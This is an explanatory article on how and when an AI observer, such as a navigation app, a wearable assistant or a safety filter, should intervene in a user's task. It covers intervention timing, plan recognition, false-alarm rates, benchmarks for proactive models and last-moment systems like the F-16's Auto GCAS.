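# When an AI system should step into a person's task: timing, safety and the user's freedom

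## A system that watches a person and can step in

Some computer systems follow what a person does during a task and can inform, warn or correct the person when the task appears to be going wrong. Car navigation is one example. Suppose a driver is going home along a country road at 60 km/h and will reach a closed bridge in six minutes. The navigation app has the closure in its data, but the driver does not know about it. The app can show an alert now, wait until the last turn-off, or show nothing and leave the driver to reach the barrier and find another way home.

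The driver here is the *user*, the person doing the task, and getting home is the *goal*. The app is the *observer*, the AI system that watches the user's actions and can step in. The *undesirable state* is the outcome to avoid, here arriving at a bridge the car cannot cross. The user may not know that this state exists. An *intervention* is anything the observer does to change the course of the task, such as showing a line of text on the map or braking the car. The *lead time* is the number of seconds or steps between an intervention and the undesirable state it should prevent. An alert now would have a lead time of six minutes.

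Drivers can already get alerts of this kind. Google has announced that Google Maps notifies them of an unexpected closure or a heavy jam ahead even when they have not started navigation, at first on Android phones in the United States. Navigation errors can also put lives at risk. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press on a lawsuit by the family of Philip Paxson, a North Carolina man who drowned in September 2022 after his car went off a collapsed bridge. The family alleges that Paxson was following Google Maps directions, and that Google had been notified of the collapse but did not update its map. If that is right, the failure came from outdated map data rather than the timing of an alert.

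### Where the question came from

Microsoft's Office 97 made the problem famous. It came with an animated assistant, by default a paperclip, that monitored what people were doing in a document and offered help, for instance with writing a letter. Many users found the offers unwelcome and badly timed, though dismissing one took little more than a click. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published principles for weighing such an offer against the disturbance it causes.

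*Models of Intervention* (Weerawardhana, Whitley and Roberts, 2022) brings the question into automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. Its "Intervention Problem" is to decide, each time a user is about to act, whether to allow the action or step in. Examples include a driver unaware of road damage ahead and a computer user about to follow an unsafe link. In both cases, the user would take much the same first steps toward the goal as toward the bad outcome. The paper therefore treats the problem as more than *plan recognition*, which means inferring a person's goal and likely next steps from the actions seen so far.

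Newer assistants watch through cameras and microphones and can act without being asked. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the examples of a pot about to boil over, a person about to leave something important behind and a worker approaching a hazardous area. Its system has a standing role and a set of permissions but no specific task. At every step, it stays silent, messages a person or makes a device act. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes augmented-reality glasses that track which step of a long procedure the wearer is on, and whether they have just begun it or are about to finish it.

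*Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition for wearable assistants, shows the decision in its simplest form. After about every eight seconds of first-person video, the model outputs either "interrupt" with a short utterance, or "silent". It can fail by interrupting too often or by staying silent when the wearer needs help. An intervention is a *false alarm* if the user was not heading for the undesirable state.

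Cameras and microphones give a system far more evidence than keystrokes did, and more to misread. Eadicicco (2026), in *AI devices that see, listen and record*, described wearing an Amazon wristband to a board-game night and mentioning a move planned for the autumn. The wristband's app later sent a useful reminder to book movers for October. Then, based on the same remark, it suggested that the move was causing anxiety about "stability", which Eadicicco had neither felt nor expressed.

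### Why people head for a bad outcome

A person may be heading for the closed bridge because they lack a fact, made a slip, or chose to. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes nearly the same distinctions in its guidance on human failure.

The driver in the opening example has sound judgement but lacks one fact, and would turn off if they knew it. HSE's nearest category is the mistake, in which people do the wrong thing believing it to be right, but that category also covers poor judgement and poor training.

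Now suppose that the driver knows about the bridge and means to take the last turn-off, but misses it while talking to a passenger. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* calls this kind of error a slip. It defines slips as "actions-not-as-planned" and says that they, like lapses of memory, occur in familiar tasks that need little conscious attention, with driving as the typical example. Even the most experienced and motivated people make slips, and more training does not eliminate these errors. A small slip can also have severe consequences. In one case from the same guide, a chemist transposed two figures while calculating quantities for a reaction, and there was no system for checking the calculation. The reaction ran with only 70% of the base it needed, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant.

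A third driver has read the closure sign but carries on, thinking they may be able to squeeze past the barrier and save twenty minutes. HSE uses the term "violation" for deliberately breaking a rule, and finds that violations are rarely malicious and that people mostly want to get the job done. But a driver can also choose to take a risk without breaking any rule, for example by driving up to see whether the bridge has reopened, which is legal but may waste twenty minutes.

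An alert gives the first driver all the information needed, reminds the second, and gives the third no new information. Whether the observer may go further than an alert with the third driver is a harder question, about authority. The app can't distinguish the three drivers, because it detects only a car going past a turn-off. Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, separate the "scene", which a system can observe, from the "context", which is what the scene means to the person in it. For example, people behave differently in the same living room depending on whether it is their own or somebody else's. Their model is a conceptual proposal that they have not yet tested, but the distinction applies directly here. The car's position is part of the scene, so the app can observe it without knowing why the driver passed the turn-off.

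A person's reasons can also be mixed. The National Weather Service's *Turn Around Don't Drown*, a US safety campaign, reports that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into hazardous flood water, and it tells drivers never to go around the barriers on a flooded road. A driver who does so has plainly chosen to take a risk but doesn't know its size, because people underestimate the force of moving water and the road underneath may have collapsed. HSE similarly cautions that a single error can be hard to place in one of its categories, and that observers often see mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

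### When to step in, and how

A system can intervene at roughly four points: well before the undesirable state, a few steps before it, at the last moment, or after the mistake. For example, suppose the road to the bridge has turn-offs five, three and one kilometres before it, and timing starts six kilometres from the bridge.

| Moment of the alert | Distance to the bridge | Lead time | Time driven undisturbed | What the driver can still do |
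|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well ahead | 6 km | 6 min | None | Take any of three turn-offs, or stop and think |
| A few steps before | 1.5 km | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 30 s | Take the one turn-off left, 30 seconds away |
| Last moment | 50 m | 3 s | 5 min 57 s | Brake hard |
| After the mistake | 0 | None | 6 min | Turn round at the barrier and drive back |

Three seconds is close to the limit. A car at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in that time and needs about 45 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of a second and a half and firm braking on a dry road. The last row assumes that there is a barrier. On a collapsed bridge without one, the driver can do nothing after the mistake, so an observer that waits until then to help is of no use.

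The example also contains two *points of no return*. The turn-off at one kilometre is the last place from which the driver can still get home without doubling back, and the spot 45 metres short of the bridge is the last place from which the driver can still avoid running onto it. The phrase is ambiguous unless the writer specifies whether it refers to reaching the goal or avoiding the undesirable state.

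Interventions also differ in form. The observer can give a fact, warn, adjust what the person is doing, or take over. Intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit, covers most of this range. The European Union requires it in all new cars sold from July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical requirements, defines an information function that communicates the speed limit to the driver, a warning function that alerts the driver to being over it, and a control function that tries to hold the car at or below it. Every system must have the information function and one of the other two. The warning differs from the fact because it is about the driver's own speed, while the limit on the dashboard is the same whatever the driver does.

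The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* describes several versions of speed assistance. One shows a warning light, then adds a sound or vibration if the driver does not respond. Another pushes the accelerator gently back against the driver's foot. The strongest slows the car automatically, which is a limited takeover because it affects only speed and ends when the driver presses the pedal a little deeper. A car that braked to a standstill whatever the driver did with the pedals would be taking over completely. Every version of speed assistance includes an *override*, the driver's power to cancel an intervention or carry on despite it. The Commission's page describes the warnings as not intervening directly, but they are light interventions in the wider sense used here.

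Jung and colleagues argue that systems should vary the strength and form of an intervention with the person's situation, rather than treat it as a simple on-or-off decision. The time available limits which forms can work. Any form will do six minutes before the car reaches the bridge, but at three seconds only a sharp warning or braking is left, because a spoken explanation would still be running when the car arrived. The system's own delay also reduces the time available. In tests by Yang and colleagues, three commercial AI models took between 14.55 and 19.81 seconds on average to show the first text of a response, including network transfer, while the researchers' own system took about one second. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 250 metres in 15 seconds.

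### What "freedom" can mean

*Freedom from interference* is how long and how fully the user acts without the observer stepping in. *Room to recover* is what the user can still do to put things right after an intervention. People call both of them freedom, but in the table one increases as the other decreases. Moving the alert from six kilometres to 50 metres increases the driver's undisturbed driving from none to almost six minutes, but reduces the available options from all of them to one.

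Delaying the alert steadily increases the driver's undisturbed time, but reduces the room to recover mostly at the turn-offs. Moving the alert from 5.9 kilometres to 5.2 gives the driver 42 more undisturbed seconds and takes away almost no room to recover, while a delay from 1.1 kilometres to 0.9 removes the last way round. The form of the intervention also matters, because a line of text on the map interferes much less than a brake does. The table leaves out the false alarms that an early alert can cause. Some drivers would have turned off at three kilometres anyway, for example to visit a friend, and did not need the alert at six.

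*Models of Intervention* uses "freedom" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In one passage, Weerawardhana and colleagues describe a trade-off between intervening and allowing the user "some freedom" to pursue the goal, meaning freedom from interference. Later, in an experiment with a sliding-block puzzle, they rank their predictors by "levels of freedom", meaning room to recover. The lowest level steps in one move before the undesirable state, and the highest steps in three moves before it, because the user then has time to take corrective action. The highest level of freedom is therefore the one with the earliest intervention.

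The *sense of control*, which researchers also call the sense of agency, is the user's feeling of being the one who causes what happens. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* gives the example of a person who flips a light switch and, when the room brightens, feels that they made the light come on. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* expresses the feeling as "I am the one who is in control of this car". *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* separates control of one's own body from control of outside events, and considers only the second relevant to partly automated driving.

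The sense of control is a feeling, so it may not match what the observer actually does. A driver whose car trims its speed very smoothly may feel fully in charge while the observer interferes all the time. Another driver may drive alone for five minutes and 57 seconds, then lose the feeling entirely when the observer brakes. An early alert probably harms the sense of control less than either intervention, since the driver still picks the turn-off and makes the turn.

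A system that watches a person makes mistakes too, and the person needs to be able to recover from them. Jung and colleagues want people to be able to defer, reject or modify what a system proposes. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, calls for research on whether wearers can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while continuing their task, and says this should reveal more than counting accepted suggestions. For example, if a navigation app suggests a detour because it has no record that a bridge reopened last week, the driver needs a way to dismiss the detour and go straight home.

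## Recognising that a plan leads to a bad state

The navigation app in the opening example has the bridge closure in its data, but it still has to predict whether the driver will reach the bridge. Someone driving on the country road could be going home across the river or to a farm on the near side. An alert helps a driver going home but is a false alarm for one going to the farm.

Plan recognition is the obvious tool for telling these drivers apart. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) studies the relevant case, in which the system watches someone who is making no effort to show what they intend. In one example, an operator on an imaginary space station opens an access panel and starts a generator. These could be the first steps towards more electrical power or more oxygen, and the model gives each goal a probability of 0.64. The probabilities can add up to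 more than one because the operator may have both goals. The operator then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat, but still has not started the oxygen generator. The probability of the power goal rises to 0.83, and that of the oxygen goal drops to 0.31. What a person has not yet done is therefore also evidence, so a driver who passes the farm gate without slowing down is probably going on to the bridge.

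Goldman and colleagues also distinguish the user's actions from those the system takes for her. In one example, plans p and q both begin with action a, but only p continues with action b. If the user performs b, the probability that she is pursuing q falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the system performs b for her, that probability stays at 0.67, because she did not choose the action. A system that has already stepped in needs this correction. For example, after an app reroutes a driver, the next turn is weak evidence of where the driver wanted to go.

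### Comparing the costs of plans

The space-station model needs a library of the plans people might follow. Ramírez and Geffner, whose method several later systems build on, replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a cheap sequence of actions leading to a goal. For each goal the user might have, the planner computes the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far, and the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The difference, Δ, measures how far out of the way the user would be going if that were the goal:

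Δ = cost of reaching g with the observed actions − cost of reaching g without them

P(observed actions | g) = e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here g is the goal, and the positive number β controls how strongly a detour counts against it. Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with the goal's prior probability, which is its probability before the user did anything.

Suppose a driver turns onto the country road. Home is 20 minutes away by that road and 22 by any other, so Δ is −2. A supermarket is 25 minutes away by that road and 21 by another, so Δ is 4. With β set to 1, the likelihood of this turn is 0.88 if the driver is going home and 0.02 if the driver is going to the supermarket. If both destinations were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the driver is going home is now about 98%.

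This works because the routes to the two destinations diverge. Weerawardhana and colleagues use a small grid to show what happens when they do not. The columns run from W to Z and the rows from 1 to 3. The user starts at W1 and wants to reach Z3, moving one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Y3, the square next to the goal, contains a pit that the user cannot see. On an open grid, there are ten shortest routes, each five moves long. Six go through the pit, and a user who does not know about it has no reason to prefer the other four.

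Suppose the user goes from W1 to X1, Y1, Y2 and then Y3, while the observer treats the goal and the pit as two places the user might be heading for. After the first move, the shortest route to the pit takes four moves whether or not it includes that move, and the shortest route to the goal takes five either way. Both differences are zero and stay zero after the second and third moves, so the method has reached no decision by the time the fourth move puts the user in the pit.

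The user wants to reach Z3 and the pit is on the way, so the pit isn't a competing goal and a faster planner would not help. A realistic prior for the pit as a goal is also close to zero, because hardly anyone intends to fall into one, and equal likelihoods leave it there. But the observer doesn't have to determine where the user is going. When the user is at Y2, it is enough to check whether the next move enters Y3, since the route through Z2 is just as short.

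### A decision on every action

The Intervention Problem turns that check into a formal definition. The observer receives six things:

- a model of the task, with its possible facts, its actions and its starting state
- the user's goal
- the undesirable state
- the history of actions it has accepted so far
- the action the user now proposes
- a set of continuations from that action that end in the undesirable state, or in both the undesirable state and the goal

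The output is Yes or No. Yes means the observer intervenes and the action does not enter the history. A full solution gives one such answer for each action in the task. The continuations that reach both states cover the pit, since the user can reach Z3 through Y3.

Weerawardhana and colleagues distinguish two ways an action can lead to an undesirable state. A *direct contributor* produces the state immediately, as the move from Y2 to Y3 does. An *indirect contributor* is part of a sequence that eventually produces both the goal and the undesirable state. Moving to X3 is an example. The user is not in the pit yet, but the only two-move route left to the goal goes through it, and the safe route takes four moves. The system needs to intervene immediately when an action is a direct contributor, but it still has some time when the action is an indirect one, and stepping in may or may not be the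 right decision.

Taken literally, the definition would mean stopping the user at the first move, because safe routes and routes through the pit both begin at W1. In practice, a classifier makes the decision. This is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into Yes and No. It needs numbers that describe how near and how likely the undesirable state is, and the *intervention graph* supplies them. The graph starts from the current state and branches into every action possible now, the state each action would produce, every action possible from there, and so on until the branches reach the goal or the undesirable state. It leaves out actions that merely undo the one before. After each action, the resulting state becomes the new starting point.

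The paper computes the numbers for a puzzle with lettered blocks. The user wants to stack T on A on D, spelling TAD. A competitor, who represents something like an attacker on a computer network, wants B on A on D, spelling BAD, and moves only blocks that the user cannot see. The user has just picked up A. The part of the graph that the paper works through has six continuations, of which five reach TAD safely and one ends in BAD. The observer gives each of the three possible next actions a probability of one third, then divides that probability again at every later branching.

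| Feature | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Average probability of the continuations that reach the undesirable state | One continuation at about 1/12, so 0.08 |
| Desirability | Average probability of the continuations that reach the goal safely | Three at about 1/12 and two at about 1/24, so 0.07 |
| Distance to the undesirable state | Average number of actions before it | 3 |
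| Distance to the goal | Average number of actions on the safe continuations | (3 + 3 + 7 + 7 + 3) / 5 = 4.6, rounded up to 5 |
| Active landmarks | Share of the facts necessary for the undesirable state that are already true | 4 of 10, so 0.4 |

BAD is closer than TAD on average, and four of the ten facts it requires are already in place, but the only path to it is fairly improbable. The classifier learns from examples how to weigh distance, required facts already in place, and path probability against each other.

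Two of the choices seem questionable. Giving every possible action the same probability assumes the user picks at random, but a person trying to spell TAD does not. Risk is also an average over the bad continuations, though one might expect a sum. If the graph contained a second path to BAD with the same probability, the risk would still be 0.08, even though the chance of reaching BAD would have doubled. The other features may partly make up for this.

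This approach requires the observer to be given the user's goal. In *Helping Humans and Agents Avoid Undesirable Consequences with Models of Intervention*, Weerawardhana (2021) also builds a version for cases where the goal is hidden, following a study of how home computer users put themselves at risk online. This version scores each action that might trigger trouble on certainty, timeliness and desirability, and combines the three scores using adjustable weights. The scores are meant to capture the trade-off between the user's safety and freedom, so whoever sets the weights partly decides how much freedom the user gets.

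### How the two approaches compare

Weerawardhana and colleagues trained four standard kinds of classifier on 20 problems, then tested them on three new sets of 20 problems, with ten action sequences per problem, for 600 test cases in all. In some problems, the user built words from blocks. In others, the user had to cross a grid without stepping on a trap, or ferry cars between ports while avoiding one that an attacker had compromised. For comparison, the researchers also ran Ramírez and Geffner's plan recognition method with two planners, and a related method called goal mirroring. These methods flagged a case whenever they identified the undesirable state as the most likely goal.

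The results are F-scores, which combine missed dangers and false alarms into one number:

F = true alarms / (true alarms + half of all false alarms and misses)

A perfect detector scores 1. The ranges below cover all the classifiers, planners and test sets.

| Type of problem | Classifiers using the graph | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Word building, direct contributors | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.43 |
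| Word building, indirect contributors | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Grid with locked squares and traps | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.23 |
| Ferry with a compromised port | 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.47 |

On a simpler grid with traps, the graph classifiers scored between 0.72 and 1.00, and plan recognition again produced many misses and false alarms.

Plan recognition almost matches the classifiers on word building with indirect contributors, where the good and bad outcomes are far apart. In one problem, the user wants to spell CUP, but the competitor puts a hidden T on the P so that the user unknowingly builds CUT. After the third of six actions, Δ is 4 for CUT and 6 for CUP, so the method correctly picks CUT.

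The researchers deliberately chose the other problems, where the gaps are large, to be hard for existing plan recognition methods. The table therefore shows that such cases exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because the correct answer for each action depends on whether it lies on a path to the undesirable state, and the classifier's inputs come from a graph of those same paths. A score of 1 means that the classifier has recovered the rule that defines the correct answers, but does not show that it can predict what a person will do.

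The graph can also be slow to build. For the word problems, a decision took about 60 milliseconds on average, but on the locked grid it took up to 5.7 seconds. A car at 60 km/h travels about 95 metres in that time. Plan recognition usually needed less than a quarter of a second, but speed doesn't help when the answer is wrong. The researchers tried a shortcut for large graphs, in which a planner generates up to 50 plans for each outcome and the observer measures which group the user's actions resemble more. The results were erratic, with F-scores on the ferry problems ranging from 0.02 to 1.00 depending on the classifier and the test set.

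All these tests assume that the observer sees every action, has a correct model of the task, and is given both the goal and the undesirable state. It therefore never has to estimate how likely a less well-informed person is to fail. The simulated user also keeps proposing actions from its original plan after the first flag. This makes recognition easier to test, because the correct response to each later action is still known, but a driver who sees a closure alert will usually change route. People also make detours and mistakes that a planner would not. For an experiment with human puzzle-solvers, the same researchers dropped the projected continuations and trained the classifiers only on the moves each person had already made.

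### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often danger occurs. Suppose that 1 step in 200 is dangerous, and that a detector flags 95% of dangerous steps (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Over 20,000 steps, 100 are dangerous and 19,900 are safe. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 995 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

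The same detector would look excellent in a test where half the steps were dangerous, because 95% of its alarms would be real. When 1 step in 200 is dangerous, its F-score is 0.16, about the same as plan recognition's F-score on the locked grid.

Better sensitivity barely helps, because a detector that caught all 100 dangerous steps would still raise 995 false alarms, and only about 9% of its alarms would still be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% would leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. An observer that makes many decisions needs an even lower rate. At one decision per second, a 5% rate means about three false alarms every minute.

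A false alarm reduces the user's freedom from interference without giving them room to recover, because there was nothing to recover from. Weerawardhana and colleagues warn that people who get many false alarms may become frustrated and turn the system off. The system then can't warn them of real bad states, despite the detector's 95% sensitivity.

### Finding the right moment in video

The planning benchmarks include the undesirable state in the input, but an assistant that watches through a camera has to detect it in the images. No planner can compute the correct moment to speak, so someone has to label it. Three papers from October 2026 do this in different ways.

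*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) uses first-person recordings of people who make a mistake during a practical task. Four annotators mark when the mistake first becomes visible. The window for a response opens when the error occurs and closes when the person completes the wrong action, so a correction within it comes during the mistake. The benchmark also includes spoken conversations in which a risk gradually emerges from what someone says, and the model has to respond in the gap before the speaker's next utterance.

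Two commercial models, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus-Realtime, responded within the window for all the video mistakes. They did so for only about 20% of the spoken risks, and the best result by any model was 24.8%. Some of that difference may come from the labels, since a pause in conversation can be much shorter than a cooking mistake. The best average on-time rate across the benchmark's six tasks, which include counting repeated actions and handling interruptions, was 53.77%.

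A response can also be on time without being useful. Chen and colleagues had another AI model judge the content separately, and only 65% of GPT-Realtime-2.1's responses to the video mistakes contained a useful correction. The on-time rate also doesn't measure false alarms, because it covers only the moments at which a response was due. A model could interrupt people who were doing everything correctly and still have a perfect on-time rate.

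*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests warnings given before harm occurs. Its benchmark has 533 samples from 429 videos. For dashcam clips, the target is the earliest time at which a viewer could reliably identify the risk of a collision. For everyday tasks such as shopping and packing, the researchers filmed scripted errors and marked the period in which help would be both justified and useful. In one video, a shopper heads for the checkout without the tomatoes on the list, and the marked period runs from 355 to 365 seconds.

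The score for a response is its correctness multiplied by e^(−0.05t), where t is the number of seconds between the response and the target. A correct response that is ten seconds off keeps 61% of its value. Repeated responses to the same target reduce the score further. The score has two versions, and neither measures whether the person still had time to act. The main version treats early and late responses alike, so a crash warning three seconds late keeps 86% of its value, even if the cars have already collided. The stricter version gives no credit for anything said before the first target, although a driver would much rather have a warning three seconds early than three seconds late.

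The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.6-Luna, averaged 46.59 out of 100 on the main version. It scored 29.85 on the scripted errors, where no other model reached 20. Cui and colleagues found that the general-purpose models they had adapted to process video continuously tended to respond too often. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three or more responses in 53 of 100 accident windows. It scored 21.27 on that task, and would have scored 71.39 without the penalty for repetition.

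Models trained to be proactive tended to have the opposite fault, staying silent when they should have spoken. MMDuet2 gave no warning in any of the accident windows, and JoyVL gave none in 79% of them. The researchers suspect the training data. The base-rate problem leads to misses here, because most moments in most videos call for silence and a model can do well in training by nearly always staying silent.

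The pattern has exceptions. GLM-4.1V-9B, a general-purpose model, was silent in 92% of the accident windows. JoyVL scored 50.62 on accidents in the version that accepts early warnings and 19.66 in the version that rejects them, so in many of the clips counted as missed it must have warned before the target rather than stayed silent.

Cui and colleagues then trained their own small model, giving extra weight to the rarer moments when it should speak. Its accident score rose from 41.78 to 87.59 when early warnings counted, but only from 30.93 to 32.88 under the stricter scoring, so nearly all of the gain came from warnings given before the labelled moment. The model did not improve on the scripted errors, for which it had no specific training examples.

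ProAgent, the household system of Yang and colleagues, splits the work between two models. A small timing model repeatedly outputs either "response" or "silence", and a larger one generates what to say or do. Annotators labelling the training videos could watch to the end and then look back for early signs of trouble, so a response window could open before the bad outcome was visible. The model received only what had happened up to each moment. The researchers labelled a period as "silence" only when they had confirmed that no intervention was needed, and left out uncertain periods. This produced about two million labelled decisions from 20,258 videos.

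In tests where the system knew what kind of help the user wanted, ProAgent's F-score was 42.43%, compared with 36.16% for the best rival, a Claude model. ProAgent produced 0.04 responses per minute that matched no labelled window, while Claude produced 2.05. ProAgent makes nearly five decisions a second, so roughly one decision in 7,000 led to an unmatched response. When the researchers gave ProAgent only a general role, such as driving assistant, its F-score fell to 33.45%. Some of the unmatched responses may still have been helpful, because the annotators did not label every moment when help would have been welcome.

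A system can easily keep its false-alarm count low by saying almost nothing. Dispider, an earlier system built for proactive responses, produced only 0.05 unmatched responses per minute in the general-role test, but its F-score was 1.09%.

ProAgent's lead also comes partly from speed. Yang and colleagues ran a separate test of 250 questions with no processing deadline, counting a first response as on time if it came within two seconds of the reference moment. Gemini 3.7 Flash was on time in 80% of cases, GPT-6 in 73.2% and ProAgent's timing model in 57.2%. The commercial models seem to be better at picking the moment, but in live use their delays of about 15 seconds can make the response too late.

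On that test, the timing model's most common error was responding too early. It responded more than two seconds before the reference moment in 28.4% of cases, too late in 4%, and not at all in 10.4%. A warning that early would rarely be a problem for a driver approaching a closed bridge.

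## The last moment at which stepping in still works

A late warning can be useless, so an observer that holds back needs to know how long it can safely wait. Engineers who design controllers for cars, robots and aircraft can calculate this by working backwards from the failure.

### Working backwards from failure

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method for a racing car. The *failure set* contains every state that already counts as a failure, such as the car being off the track or touching another car. The *safety margin*, g(x), measures how far the state x is from failure, and is negative inside the failure set. For a driver approaching a collapsed bridge with no barrier, g could be the distance left before the edge.

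A driver can have a positive margin and still be unsafe. A car 20 metres from the edge has a margin of 20 metres whether it is parked or doing 100 km/h. The *safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the car out of the failure set indefinitely, so it includes the parked car but not the fast one.

To find the safe set, the method gives each state a second number, the *safety value* V(x):

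V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here u is an action, and f(x, u) is the state that follows if the driver takes action u in state x. The "max" part is the highest value among the states that the possible actions lead to. The "min" part is the lower of that value and the current margin. V is therefore the smallest margin the car will have from now on if the driver acts as well as possible. The safe set is every state where V is zero or more.

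V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer finds it by iteration. It first sets V equal to g everywhere, then repeatedly uses the equation to update V in every state until the values stop changing.

Suppose a car drives on a road made of squares. In each step the car moves forward by a number of squares equal to its speed, and the driver then lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one. The margin is the number of squares left before the edge, so it is 0 on the last square of road and negative beyond it. The table gives V for each speed and number of squares left.

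| Speed | 6 left | 5 left | 4 left | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | −6 |

Suppose a car is at speed 2 with three squares left. If the driver brakes, the car moves to one square left at speed 1. If the driver brakes again, it stops on the last square. The smallest margin along the way is 0, and no other choice gives a larger one, so V is 0.

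With a margin of two squares at the same speed, the car is still on the road, but V is −1 because even immediate braking takes it over the edge. Roboticists call this an *inevitable collision state*. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) defines it as a state from which safe recovery is impossible whatever controls are applied. Every negative number in the table marks one, and the zeros mark the last states from which the car can still avoid the edge.

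### Leaving the user alone until zero

A *safety filter* is a program that changes the user's control inputs only when they would lead to failure. The simplest kind is the *last-resort filter*. While V is positive, it passes every input through unchanged, so the user has full freedom from interference. When V reaches zero, at the boundary of the safe set, the filter takes over completely and applies the action with the highest value, which here is braking.

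On a grid this coarse, V can go from positive to negative without reaching zero. A car at speed 2 with four squares left has a V of 1, so the filter leaves the driver alone. If the driver keeps the same speed, the next state has two squares left and a V of −1, and it is too late to take over. The filter needs either much shorter steps or a way to check where the driver's chosen action leads. Oh and colleagues define a version of the value, Q(x, u), for a state and an action together. With four squares left at speed 2, Q is 1 for braking and −1 for keeping the same speed. A filter that checks Q would step in here if the driver chose to keep the same speed, one step before the rule based on V alone.

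### The goal has an earlier deadline

The filter protects the driver only from what its designer put in the failure set. Suppose the turning for home is on the square with five left, and the car can take it only at speed 1. At speed 3, the driver has to start braking with ten squares left, so that the car moves three squares, then two, and reaches the turning at speed 1. If the driver starts braking with nine squares left, it is too late.

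At speed 3, the last chance to avoid the edge comes six squares from it. Between nine squares and seven, V is still positive and the filter does nothing, although the driver can no longer get home. Other points of no return involve no danger, such as a one-way door out of a kitchen where someone still has something to do. A filter that guards only against harm would never step in there.

A designer can also calculate the deadline for helping the driver reach a goal, by working backwards from the turning instead of the edge. But this requires the observer to know where the driver is going, which brings back the difficulties of plan recognition. The deadline for avoiding harm doesn't depend on the driver's goal, and Broad and colleagues built their system for users who may not have one.

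### Each form of intervention has its own deadline

The "max" in the formula assumes that someone takes the best action immediately. This is nearly true of automatic braking, but a warning works only after the driver has noticed it, understood it and moved a foot to the brake.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is:

speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 400 / 16 = 25 metres

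A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 30 metres before braking, so a warning must come at least 55 metres before the edge. The same calculation gives deadlines for two gentler interventions.

| Intervention | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Latest point to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hard braking | 0 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| Sharp warning, then the driver brakes hard | 30 m | 25 m | 55 m |
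| Automatic gentle braking at 3 m/s² | 0 m | 67 m | 67 m |
| Three-second spoken message, then the driver reacts and brakes hard | 90 m | 25 m | 115 m |

An observer that can brake hard can leave the driver alone for 30 metres longer than one that can only warn. In general, the milder the intervention, the earlier it has to come. Someone who wants a system never to take the controls therefore has to accept earlier warnings, and probably more false alarms. At higher speeds, a sharp warning has to come more metres before the point where automatic hard braking would begin, though the gap in seconds stays the same. At 40 m/s, the car needs 100 metres to brake and travels another 60 metres while the driver reacts, which still takes 1.5 seconds. Gentle braking has to begin 2.1 seconds before hard braking would at 20 m/s, and 4.2 seconds before at 40 m/s, so its gap grows in seconds as well as metres.

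### A system built to act as late as possible

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which waits until almost the last moment before the jet would hit the ground, then takes over and pulls it up. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground when they become disoriented, fixate on a target or pass out in a hard turn. Weber (2024), writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this type.

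Amy Burns, the laboratory's programme manager for collision avoidance, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had previously had six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the systems often warned so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. Later warnings would have avoided the annoyance, but Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* explains that a last-moment alert in an F-16 comes too late for a person to understand it and recover. The engineers therefore had to persuade pilots to let the system take control.

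Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, a US Air Force dissertation, lists the system's design requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Under the first requirement, the system manoeuvres the aircraft only when doing so is very unlikely to make things worse. For example, it switches itself off if it can't verify its orientation sensors, according to *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from the FAA VAIL project, a US aviation-safety project that is building open-source versions of the system. Under the second, the system leaves the pilot free to fly the mission. Avoiding collisions comes third because the system can do so only if it meets the first two requirements and pilots leave it switched on.

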